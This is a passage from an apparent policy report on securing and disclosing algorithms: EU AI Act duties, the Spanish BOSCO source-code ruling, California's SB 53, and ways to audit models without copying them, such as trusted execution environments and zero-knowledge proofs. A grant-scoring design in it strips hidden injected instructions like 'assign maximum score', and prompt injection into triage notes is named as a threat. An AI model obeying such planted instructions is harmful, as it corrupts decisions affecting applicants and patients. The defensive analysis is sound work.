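The duty is supposed to grow with the stakes, since protections must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". But the AI Act doesn't divide the high-risk class into further grades, so the supplier decides how much more protection a triage model needs than a tool that screens job applicants. The duty applies only to high-risk systems. This leaves out the bank's fraud detector, the critical system with the best case for secrecy, because Annex III covers credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Banks do have security duties under other EU law, such as the Digital Operational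 Resilience Act.

### When does Article 15 apply?

Companies do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A triage model could belong to both groups if it is also a medical device. Under the Omnibus, such a system should go through the medical device assessment. The Omnibus sets no separate date for systems in both groups, so a cautious supplier would work to the earlier date.

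The harmonised standards were late, which is one reason for the delay. These are European standards that turn a law's general requirements into technical ones, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Without them, a supplier has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means. ETSI's standard for AI security does not fill the gap, because no EU law attaches a presumption of compliance to it. It was also still partly unsettled in July which systems are high-risk, when the Commission had issued only draft guidelines, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). Guidance on combining the Act with product safety law is due by August 2027.

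Suppliers have longer to comply for systems already on the market. A supplier that first sells its triage model in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting Article 15 until it significantly changes the design. But if the system is intended for public authorities, which probably include many public hospitals, the supplier and the user must comply by 2 August 2030. This rule gives suppliers a reason to put off redesigns, including ones that would make the product more secure, though it would be unfair to make every supplier rebuild a working product immediately.

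### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026.

The Act divides products by core function into an ordinary class, two "important" classes and a "critical" class. Password managers and general-purpose voice assistants for the home are in the lower important class, firewalls are in the higher one, and gateways for smart electricity meters are critical. Using AI does not move a product into a higher class.

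Products in all four classes must meet the same essential requirements, which cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each manufacturer applies them according to its own risk assessment. The classes differ in how the manufacturer has to prove compliance. The maker of an ordinary product can assess it alone, while the maker of a firewall needs an outside assessor. This seems a better use of criticality than requiring more encryption for more important products, because an outside assessor can catch a weak backup plan as well as a weak cipher.

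The Omnibus amends the AI Act so that a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and has the declaration to prove it. This could save the grid model's supplier from doing the same work twice. It would not help with a triage model that is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

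### The second scale: what a model can do

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, regardless of how customers use it.

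Article 55 requires the developers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Theft is a central concern in the recitals, which explain the law's purpose. Recital 115 mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 115*). This is the closest EU law comes to the proposal that developers should keep algorithms secret, but the requirement depends on the model's capability, not on how critical its use is.

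"Adequate" is as vague as "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems with both Article 15 and Article 55. For Article 55, developers at least have more detailed guidance in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

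A developer that signs this chapter must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. These are roughly the attackers in RAND's third category. The developer then has to take measures such as these:

- keeping track of every copy of the unreleased weights;
- encrypting those weights in storage and in transit;
- screening staff who could reach them;
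- having outsiders review its security.

ASIS International, an association of security managers, points out that the chapter also covers physical security. Developers may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable, so this duty grows with the stakes. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because there is nothing left to protect.

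The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Signing helps a developer show that it complies with Article 55 but, as the Omnibus confirms, does not create a presumption of compliance. Article 55 itself is binding and has applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code requires developers to consider insiders but does not specify how sophisticated an insider they must be able to stop. The Office may have to settle questions like this one. Anthropic, for example, signed the Code, but the security standard it applies to its models excludes sophisticated insiders.

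### A triage tool built on a frontier model

The two scales give different answers for the same systems.

| System | Security duty because of its use? | Security duty because of its model? |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | No | No |
| Bank's fraud detector | No, because of the exception for fraud | No |
| Triage model that scores a dozen fields | Yes | No |
| Grid-balancing model | Yes, if its failure would endanger people | No |
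| Frontier model that drafts advertisements | No | Yes |
| Triage tool built on a frontier model | Yes, for the tool's provider | Yes, for the model's developer |

A company might sell hospitals a tool that sends nurses' notes to a frontier model and turns the reply into an urgency score. Under Article 15, the company must deal with prompt injection in the notes and attempts to change the scores. Under Article 55, the model's developer must guard the weights. *Recital 114* says that the developer's duty applies whether it offers the model on its own or as part of another product. Neither has to do the other's job, which is sensible because the company doesn't hold the weights and the developer doesn't see how the hospital uses the tool.

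An outage could fall outside both Article 55 and Article 15. Article 55 concerns large-scale harm, and a failure that stops triage in a few hospitals for an afternoon would probably not count. Under Article 15, a system's resilience "may" involve a backup, so a backup is optional. The hospital should therefore write the fallback into its contract instead of relying on either article.

The tool will usually have two supervisors as well. The AI Office oversees the model, and a national authority oversees the tool. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises both only if the same company or group made them. Otherwise, a national inspector who suspects a fault in the model may have to ask the AI Office to investigate.

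A hospital can also become a provider without meaning to. If it sets up a general-purpose assistant to do triage, it takes on the provider's duties, including Article 15. The assistant's original provider then has to help with information and technical access, and the Omnibus adds fines for refusing. But the original provider owes no such help if it clearly said that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, so the hospital should read the terms before it builds anything.

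### The United States: frontier developers and voluntary access

The US has no general law like Article 15. The state laws aimed at frontier AI apply to developers and do not cover how a hospital or a bank uses a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses frontier developers.

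The New York law protects the right asset for this group of companies, but it lets each company choose its own level of security. A developer that keeps a modest promise could comply more easily than one that falls short of an ambitious one. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or little more than 1% of what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4. Publishing the promises may be the stronger incentive, since customers and journalists can compare them.

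Federal policy in 2026 has relied on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and describes this as a voluntary framework, according to R&D World (2026). The order applies to models that pass a threshold for cyber capability on a classified benchmark. It gives the government time to prepare for what a model can do to other people's software, but a developer could cooperate fully and still store its own model's weights insecurely.

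In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights and closed models trained with less computing power than the leading open-weight model. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on companies and the damage to relations with countries the rule placed in a lower tier. The second objection was mainly about limits on chips, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether controls on weights would have worked.

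### China: a scale based on harm

China's general rules for computer systems come closer to scaling security with criticality. Its multi-level protection scheme, set out in administrative measures of 2007 and now part of the Cybersecurity Law, has five levels. Damage to a level 1 system could harm only individuals or organisations, while damage to a level 5 system would do exceptionally serious harm to national security. Operators must have level 3 systems assessed every year and level 4 systems every six months.

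A system gets one rating for its information and another for its service, and its overall level is the higher of the two. The overall level, like the single rating under FIPS 200, does not show whether a system needs secrecy or reliability.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) require a provider to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. "Security" here includes the content a model generates for the public. A popular chatbot could therefore face a review that a hospital's triage model would not, even though an attack on the triage model could kill someone.

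### What makes security rules work?

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how American rules worked for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The rules mostly existed because companies spend too little on security when others would suffer from a breach. The same is true of frontier weights, since a developer would suffer only a small part of the harm if someone used its stolen model in an attack.

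According to the study, such rules need an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for failure. One failure it describes was in the electricity industry, which ran its own voluntary standards for years, though some companies did not fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable after the blackout of 2003, the largest in the grid's history.

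Self-assessment has a particularly poor record. US health care providers at first judged for themselves whether they protected patients' records as the law required. When officials began auditing a sample, they found that many providers lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also relied on its contractors to assess themselves, until audits in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poorly protected information. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to stay eligible for contracts.

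Audits require enough staff, though. The office that enforces the health rules covers more than a million organisations and at one point had 60 investigators, about one for every 16,000. Outside checks can also be unreliable. Some of the scanning tools used to approve companies for handling payment cards missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Nuclear regulation avoids several of these problems. No plant can operate without a licence, which the regulator can suspend, and inspectors concentrate on plants that report serious or repeated problems. A few dozen sites are much easier to license and inspect than a million clinics.

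This record is a warning for the AI Act, under which suppliers check their own compliance with Article 15 for every Annex III use except biometrics. The grid model would reach the market with only its supplier's assessment, and so would a triage model that did not need an outside assessment as a medical device. National authorities can inspect both later, but will need the staff to do so.

Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which rules led to the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. They also acknowledge that they interviewed few current employees of AI laboratories. The study is good evidence that companies often fail to follow rules nobody checks, but weaker evidence that following the rules keeps attackers out.

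### Named controls or "appropriate" security?

Articles 15 and 55 are both flexible rules, which specify a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. A prescriptive rule would require a particular control, such as encrypting stored weights with a cipher of a given strength.

Prescriptive rules are easier to follow and to check. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for handling classified information were easier to comply with because they left little doubt. But such rules can be unsuitable for some sites. A rule requiring a fence around dangerous chemicals makes sense for a factory but very little for a university laboratory in the middle of an open campus, where locks on the building would work better. Companies may also do only what the rules require and stop thinking about what else could go wrong.

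Flexible rules suit different sites and leave room for new methods, but they work only if the company can assess its own risks and someone competent reviews the result. Small health care providers struggled with the risk assessments US law required. Legal scholars are still working out what counts as appropriate under the AI Act. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, for example, proposes "conceptual tests". A ten-person company that sells triage software can't wait for scholars to agree.

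Whether the law sets detailed or flexible rules should depend on how similar the regulated companies are. The payment card industry could write detailed rules because every shop and bank was protecting the same kind of data. Frontier developers are similar to one another too, since there are only a few, they all hold very large files of weights, and they face many of the same thieves. A regulator could reasonably require each of them to list every copy, encrypt stored weights, limit access and let outside testers try to break in. Hospitals, factories and power grids have much less in common, so Article 15's flexibility suits them. The weakness of Article 15 is that so few suppliers need an outside assessor.

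Detailed rules also go out of date. An independent review found that the US cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants had not been updated for more than a decade. To allow for this, the card industry lets a company use a different control if it can show that the control achieves the same objective, and the EU's Code does something similar. The burden of proof is then on the company that wants to depart from the list, which is fairer to a small supplier than making it write the list itself.

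The Omnibus also lets small suppliers use a simplified form for technical documents and scale their quality management to their size, but they must still provide the level of protection the Act requires. This limit is right, because a false triage score is just as dangerous to a patient when it comes from a small company.

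## When must an algorithm be disclosed despite the security risk?

Laws on AI security require organisations to protect their systems, but other laws can require them to show outsiders how their software works. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court weighed these duties in a case about BOSCO, a program that decides which households get a discount on their electricity. BOSCO follows rules that people wrote and does not learn from data, so only part of the court's reasoning applies to AI models.

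### A rejected widow and a request for code

A Spanish decree of 2017 sets the conditions for the discount, such as income and family circumstances. An electricity company enters an applicant's details into BOSCO, which returns yes or no without giving a reason. The company must follow that answer, as Boix Palop (2026) explains in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*.

Rejected applicants began contacting Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies. One was a widowed pensioner whom BOSCO had rejected automatically. She was entitled to the discount regardless of her income, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* by FSFE, which campaigns for free software. FSFE adds that about 1.5 million people got the discount after BOSCO's review, down from 2.4 million under the previous scheme. The drop does not show how many people BOSCO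 wrongly refused, because the conditions had become stricter and everyone had to register again.

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry in charge of BOSCO for its technical specification, test results and source code. According to *El impacto del Caso Bosco* (Wisner Glusko, 2025), the ministry did not reply, so Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which oversees access to public information. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over the documents but let it withhold the code on intellectual property grounds. The council did not accept that publishing the code of a benefits program would endanger national security.

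Civio found errors from the design documents alone and reported them to the government. So a large part of the benefit of disclosure came from documents that would be much less useful to an attacker than the code. But the documents described how BOSCO was supposed to work, and Civio could not check whether the program worked that way.

Civio went to court for the code and lost twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. Both courts accepted the security argument that the council had rejected and ordered Civio to pay €3,500 in costs. Meanwhile, the council stopped opposing the release. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned both decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the code.

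### Why did the security evidence fail?

The government relied on two expert reports. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* describes the first, by a senior ministry official responsible for information technology. The official claimed that anyone with the code could attack the ministry's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency, and reach the tax and social security databases that BOSCO consults. The official also warned of scams using the ministry's image, and said the ministry had no technical means to mitigate the attacks. In the second report, an expert from Spain's National Cryptologic Centre argued that opening any source code leads to vulnerabilities.

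Some of these claims were weak. Scammers can already copy the ministry's logo from its website. Civio pointed out that the code should not contain passwords for other databases. If it did, every programmer who had worked on it could already misuse them. The government had also published the code of Radar Covid, its contact-tracing app, while fighting to keep BOSCO's secret.

The cryptologic centre made a more serious argument, which the National High Court accepted in 2024: "revealing the code objectively increases the severity of vulnerabilities in any computer application". This is partly true, because an attacker with the code can search it for flaws instead of probing the running system from outside. But the argument applies to every program, so a court that accepts it can decide the case without examining the particular program in dispute.

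The Supreme Court made the same objection. According to Civio, it held that the lower courts had accepted the reports uncritically, without weighing the interests in this case, and that their reasoning would let the state automatically refuse every request for source code. The court added that an agency can usually foresee the risks of publishing code and design the software to withstand them. It also distinguished the code from the data, since Civio had not asked for anyone's personal records.

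The court also said that openness can improve security, because an agency that expects scrutiny will take more care and outside reviewers may find flaws it missed. The court called this benefit "equally hypothetical", so Boix Palop overstates the point when he says it concluded that exposure makes software more secure. The court needed only the weaker claim that a general fear cannot outweigh a specific public interest.

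Boix Palop reads the ruling as reversing the burden of proof, so that the state must now show concretely how releasing a program would create a critical risk. A convincing report on BOSCO might have named a component, shown how an attacker could exploit it, and explained why the ministry could not repair it before release. An agency that can describe a flaw this precisely can often fix it, so good evidence should more often delay disclosure than prevent it. The exceptions are systems that are very hard to repair, such as old industrial equipment.

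The intellectual property argument failed for a similar reason. The government did not explain how sharing the code would harm it, and the court gave the government's rights less weight because the state owned BOSCO and did not sell it.

### What the court left open

Under the court's ruling, agencies can still refuse a request for source code if they justify the refusal and weigh the interests in that case. Several facts favoured disclosure of BOSCO's code: the program made the decision by itself and gave no reasons, its applicants were vulnerable, and no independent authority checked such programs. The court also noted that errors in software have a "multiplier effect". One wrong line in BOSCO can lead to the refusal of every family in the same position, many more than a clerk would harm by misreading a form.

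Spanish lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Alejandro Huergo Lora, whose criticism Boix Palop summarises, thinks it depends too much on the facts of the case to create a general rule, since the state owned the software and the court praised Civio's role as a watchdog. He had earlier compared BOSCO to a calculator and argued that applicants who want an error corrected can appeal without seeing the source code, just as they could appeal an official's decision without access to the official's mind.

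An answer that comes without reasons is harder to appeal than the comparison with a calculator suggests. An appeal also corrects only one decision at a time, and only for people who suspect a mistake. Boix Palop is probably right that Civio's reputation was not decisive, because Spanish law lets anyone request public information without proving a special interest. But as Huergo Lora points out, a private company that had written BOSCO and sold it to several governments would have had a stronger claim to secrecy. The ruling does not settle how a court should weigh such a claim. An agency can avoid much of this problem by requiring access to the code in its contract with the supplier.

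Another gap concerns software that advises an official instead of deciding. The government called BOSCO only a support tool, but the court disagreed because nobody reviewed its answers. An agency could try to avoid the ruling by having an employee approve each answer. Boix Palop argues that officials rarely contradict a system they consider reliable, so the software still decides in practice. He gives little evidence for this, but an agency could easily test it by recording how often its staff overrule the software. If they almost never do, the case for disclosure is nearly as strong as it was for BOSCO.

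Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025 and made enforcing the ruling one of its aims for 2026. In August, Vink (2026) reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests, including to social security and public employment services, and recording the arguments agencies use to resist. He does not mention any handover of BOSCO's code. The ministry had earlier released the functional analysis and use cases, which Civio has put online with other files from the case.

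The judgment binds only Spanish authorities. France has treated source code as a government document since 2016, although its courts have sometimes blocked access, according to FSFE. A Dutch request for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates failed.

### What do attackers and reviewers gain?

The best argument for security by obscurity is that it delays attackers. Most software contains flaws its owner has not found, and an attacker without the code may take months to find one or may choose an easier target. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone helpful will read the code. An organisation was willing to spend seven years on BOSCO, but attackers may be the only people interested in a small council's parking software.

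AI has strengthened this argument since 2018, because an attacker can now have a model search published code cheaply. Defenders can do the same, as Mozilla did with Firefox, whose code is public. An agency with the staff to search its code and repair it before release may be safer as a result, while one that publishes old code with nobody to maintain it will probably be less safe.

The argument against relying on secrecy is that it tends to fail without warning. Former employees remember how the system works, contractors keep copies, and intruders steal code without the owner knowing. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle therefore assume that the attacker already knows the system. Secrecy also hides mistakes from the people they harm. A widow who wants to know why BOSCO rejected her usually has only lawful means of finding out, whereas a criminal can try to break into the system.

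How these arguments balance depends on what the owner releases.

| What the owner releases | What reviewers gain | What attackers or cheats gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for who qualifies | They can compare the rules with the law | Very little if the law is already public |
| Source code | They can check that the program follows the rules | Help in finding flaws in this program |
| Passwords and encryption keys | Nothing | Immediate access |
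| Rules for choosing which claims to investigate | They can check for unfair targeting | Advice on how to avoid investigation |
| Weights of a learned model | They can test the model on any case | A working copy, and possibly personal data |

An organisation can publish code and withhold keys without making its decisions less accountable, because nobody needs a key to judge whether a decision was fair. VisitScotland, Scotland's tourism agency, has a policy of publishing the code of all its new digital projects, and a process to make sure the published code leaves out keys to internal and external services.

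Agencies also worry that applicants will game the rules, but this was a minor concern with BOSCO because the conditions were already in the decree. Someone who meets them is entitled to the discount, even if they read the decree first. A false claim about income is fraud whether or not the applicant has seen the code, and agencies can guard against it by checking the claim against tax records.

Gaming is a problem when a program relies on signs that people can easily change. If a benefits office investigates every claim above €900, cheats who know this will claim €899. The office could publish the kinds of information it uses and how often it investigates different groups, but keep the exact limit private. It could also pick some claims at random so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check. Some rules are hard to game even when everyone knows them. Spanish prisons have used the same table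 of risk factors since 1993 to decide on temporary leave. Civio has built a public simulator of the table, but knowing how it works doesn't let a prisoner erase an earlier conviction.

An agency should publish the rules that determine people's rights, and usually the code that applies them, once it has removed any secret keys and had a reasonable time to fix known flaws. Secrecy is easier to justify where the rules exist to catch people trying to avoid them, or where a flaw could cause serious harm before anyone could fix it. Even then, someone outside the agency should be able to check the system in confidence.

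### If BOSCO had been a learned model

Suppose the ministry replaced BOSCO with a model trained on past decisions. The source code would show how the ministry trained the model but not why the model refused a particular widow. The reason would be in the weights, which might be millions of numbers that no reviewer could read as rules. The model might also have learned from BOSCO's mistakes to refuse widows, and reviewers could not find that error by reading the code.

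Boix Palop accepts that people cannot read a learned model as they read a regulation, and concludes that agencies should disclose more about such a model, including its training data and technical parameters. He is right that complexity is no excuse for secrecy, but this disclosure would create a privacy risk that did not arise with BOSCO. The Supreme Court could order the release of BOSCO's code without exposing personal data. A learned model's training data would consist of people's applications, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct some of them from the model's weights. The privacy claim that failed in 2025 could therefore succeed for a learned model if the ministry tested the model and showed that such reconstruction was possible.

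The demand for specific evidence applies well to AI models, as does the point about multiplied errors, since one bad model can refuse thousands of people. But different information would reveal the error. Reviewers could submit two applications that are identical except that one comes from a married pensioner and the other from a widow, and compare the answers. They would also want to know where the training data came from and how often the model was wrong for each group of applicants.

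An agency could publish an AI system's error rates with little risk to security, and they can reveal more than its code. Civio also investigated an AI system for detecting skin cancer and reported that it missed one in three melanomas and mistook one in five harmless moles for cancer. Its developers had trained it almost entirely on white patients. A patient can understand these error rates at once, but someone with the model's weights would still have to run it on many photographs to learn them.

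### An explanation instead of the code

The EU's Court of Justice considered a different kind of disclosure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she might not pay. Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, refused to explain fully how it had used her data, claiming that the logic was a trade secret.

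The court held that EU data protection law entitles a person in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. For example, the company could say that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two years instead of one.

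The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It also held that a country's law may not normally exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is close to the Spanish court's view that property rights do not automatically outweigh disclosure, but Civio won access to a whole program, while the Austrian customer won an understandable account of one decision.

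For most people, an explanation is more useful than the code. A rejected widow could do little with thousands of lines of code, but she could act on a letter explaining that BOSCO had not taken her pension into account. An explanation also reveals much less to attackers, though the company should still limit how many one person can request. Someone who collected hundreds of statements about what would have changed a result could start to work out the scoring rules, much as an attacker can extract a model by querying it.

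Individual explanations are a poor way to find errors that affect a whole group. Each of 10,000 widows might receive an accurate explanation of her own refusal without learning that the others had been refused too. Someone still has to examine the whole system to find such errors, so the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is no substitute for the one on BOSCO.

### Different readers under the AI Act

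The EU's AI Act requires different information for different readers. BOSCO would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. A replacement that used machine learning would be high-risk, since Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The documentation duties for such a system will apply from December 2027, at the same time as the security duty in Article 15.

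| Reader | What they can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Authority inspecting a high-risk system | Technical documentation, including the design logic, test results and security measures | Duty of confidentiality |
| The same authority | Source code | Only if other checks are not enough |
| Organisation using a high-risk system | Instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known risks | Enough to use the system properly |
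| Developer building on a general-purpose model | The model's capabilities and limits, and how to integrate it | The supplier may protect trade secrets |
| Person affected by a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Does not cover critical infrastructure |
| The public | An entry in an EU database, and a summary of what a general-purpose model was trained on | Little technical detail |

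A developer building a triage tool on a general-purpose language model, for example, would need to know that the model handles abbreviations badly, so that they could test the tool for mistakes in reading nurses' notes. They would not need the model's weights or the supplier's training methods. The hospital would need even less information, mainly how often the tool is wrong and when a nurse should overrule it.

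Regulators can get the source code of a high-risk system only if they give reasons and meet two conditions. They must need the code to assess whether the system complies, and they must have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. This protects suppliers from routine requests for source code. It could also delay an urgent investigation if a supplier disputed whether the other checks had been insufficient.

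The Act gives regulators access to training data more readily than to source code, subject to security safeguards. This makes some sense for a learned model, because a missing group of patients is easier to spot in the data than in a training script. But a hospital's training data may be more sensitive than its code, so an inspector who copies the patient records could create a bigger security risk than one who reads the code.

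A regulator that collects sensitive files from many companies becomes a target for attackers. Article 78 of the Act therefore requires authorities to ask only for strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and delete it when they no longer need it. They must also respect trade secrets, including source code. Inspectors can reduce the risk further by examining a system where it already runs, without taking a copy.

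Boix Palop objects that the Act mainly treats AI as a product for sale and does not generally require source code to be made public. He thinks full disclosure is often unreasonable for competing private companies, but usually reasonable for a public authority exercising power over citizens. The Act's inspection rules do not stop a country from giving its citizens wider access to the authorities' own software, so a ruling like the one on BOSCO can fill part of this gap. Where an authority buys a learned model from a company, confidential inspection may be the most that outsiders can get.

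### SB 53: publish the practice and redact the details

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the same idea to security measures. Like New York's RAISE Act, it requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. They may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full version for five years.

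A developer could say, for instance, that two people must approve any export of weights and that it limits how fast data can leave its network, and could name the kinds of attackers it aims to stop. It could redact the names of the approvers, the exact limit and the location of the monitoring equipment. Customers could then compare its promises with those of competitors, while a thief would learn little that was useful unless the defences were already too weak.

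The developer decides what to redact, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a sensitive detail or hides an embarrassing weakness. A developer could write "We withheld the number of staff with access to the weights for security reasons" whether that number was five or five thousand. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework, and it protects some employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But nobody has to approve the redactions beforehand, so they would be more credible if an independent reviewer compared the full and public versions.

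SB 53 also does not require developers to report every theft of a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer might never have to report that someone had copied its best model. The state can keep the reports it receives out of public records, so requiring developers to report more thefts confidentially need not help other thieves.

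### When the system is critical

The more critical a system is, the stronger the arguments for both secrecy and disclosure. An attack on a triage model can kill patients, which is a reason to keep useful information from attackers. But an undiscovered error can also kill patients without any attack, and letting more people examine the model could help find it. A hospital that treats "critical" only as an argument for secrecy ignores the risk of undiscovered errors.

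A hospital that uses a model for triage can publish the model's inputs, its error rates for different groups of patients, and the procedure for overruling its scores. Patients and doctors could then notice, for example, that the model underrates heart attacks in women. An attacker would gain little, since the hospital would withhold the weights, the patient records and the layout of its network. Independent reviewers could examine those in confidence.

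The case for publishing the grid model is weaker. Few households could find a mistake in how it balances power stations, and a detailed description could help someone plan a blackout. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. It excludes critical infrastructure from the right to an explanation of individual decisions. Suppliers must register these systems nationally instead of in the EU's public database, but regulators can still inspect them.

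Secrecy may also be least effective against the attackers who most threaten the grid. A foreign state can bribe an employee or break into a supplier to learn how the system works, so hiding the design would mostly slow weaker attackers. The electricity company should therefore give outside engineers enough access to search for dangerous flaws. It should also change the reviewers every few years, because a small group that sees the same system repeatedly can start to overlook the same mistakes.

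## Can outsiders check a model without receiving a copy?

The outside engineers can search the grid model for flaws without receiving a copy. They could send it test inputs through an interface, work on the company's premises under supervision, or run their tests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The company could also give them a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. All four methods leave the weights with their owner, but they support different conclusions.

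Most outside testing relies on queries. Evaluators give a model questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. A reviewer of the triage model could enter the same symptoms for a man and a woman and compare the scores. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR it is very hard to know whether such results hold outside the test. Queries also cannot show that customers will get the same model that was tested.

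A developer who sees the test questions can train the model on them, so some evaluators now hide the questions from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers as saying that, in one such arrangement, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### A design for grant applications

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep a model secret while producing evidence of which model ran. Researchers have used TEEs for safety benchmarks, so that outsiders can check which model was tested and that nobody changed the results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) adapts the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency holds the scoring rubric, and the model may be held by the agency or provided by an outside company.

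Each application would go through these steps:

1. The agency computes a hash of the applicant's original file and logs it.
2. A program removes anything a human reader would not see, such as white text on a white background. It records suspicious instructions like "assign maximum score", then hashes the cleaned text.
3. When the TEE starts, the processor measures the software, weights, rubric and prompt template, and signs the result.
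4. An independent verifier compares this measurement with a public manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency signed when it adopted the policy.
5. The model scores the cleaned text inside the TEE. Before anything leaves, the TEE signs a bundle containing the hashes, the measurement, the time, and the scores with their written reasons.
6. The agency adds the bundle to a log that exposes later changes, and a human panel makes the funding decision.

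An auditor, or an applicant who has the bundle, can check that the agency logged the right file, that the TEE loaded the approved model and rubric, and that nobody altered the scores afterwards. The weights, the wording of the rubric and the model's intermediate reasoning stay hidden.

Bicakci reports no prototype or tests, and some details need more work. The cleaning program runs outside the TEE, so a dishonest employee could delete a paragraph before the program hashes the cleaned text, and every later check would still pass. An auditor can catch this only by rerunning the program on the original file. The design also doesn't stop an agency from scoring an application several times and logging only the result it likes. Preventing that would require a numbered record of every run.

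The public manifest could also reveal which model the agency uses, if that model is open-weight. An applicant could hash the published files of likely models, find the one that matches, and practise on their own copy. Including a secret random number in the hash, and giving that number only to the auditor, would prevent this.

The evidence is only as reliable as the manifest and the hardware. Bicakci warns that an agency maintaining its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and prefers an independent custodian. Researchers have forged attestation reports on Intel and AMD hardware. Some of these attacks required physical access to the machine, so an auditor should also be wary of a server in the agency's own building.

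Some criteria, like the conditions for Spain's electricity discount, are safe to publish. Bicakci would hide the whole rubric so that applicants cannot write for the model instead of improving their research, but an applicant who writes a clear data-sharing plan after reading that the agency wants one is not cheating.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs the model, keeps the intermediate results, and builds a proof that the answer follows from the committed weights and the prompt. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

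With a technique such as sumcheck, the checker doesn't have to repeat the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses sumcheck for large language models. Sumcheck also works on the two-weight triage model, where weights 3 and 2 and inputs 4 and 5 give a score of 22.

The provider writes the weights as a line, 3 − *x*, which equals 3 when *x* is 0 and 2 when *x* is 1. The inputs become 4 + *x* in the same way. Multiplying the two gives

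(3 − *x*)(4 + *x*) = 12 − *x* − *x*²

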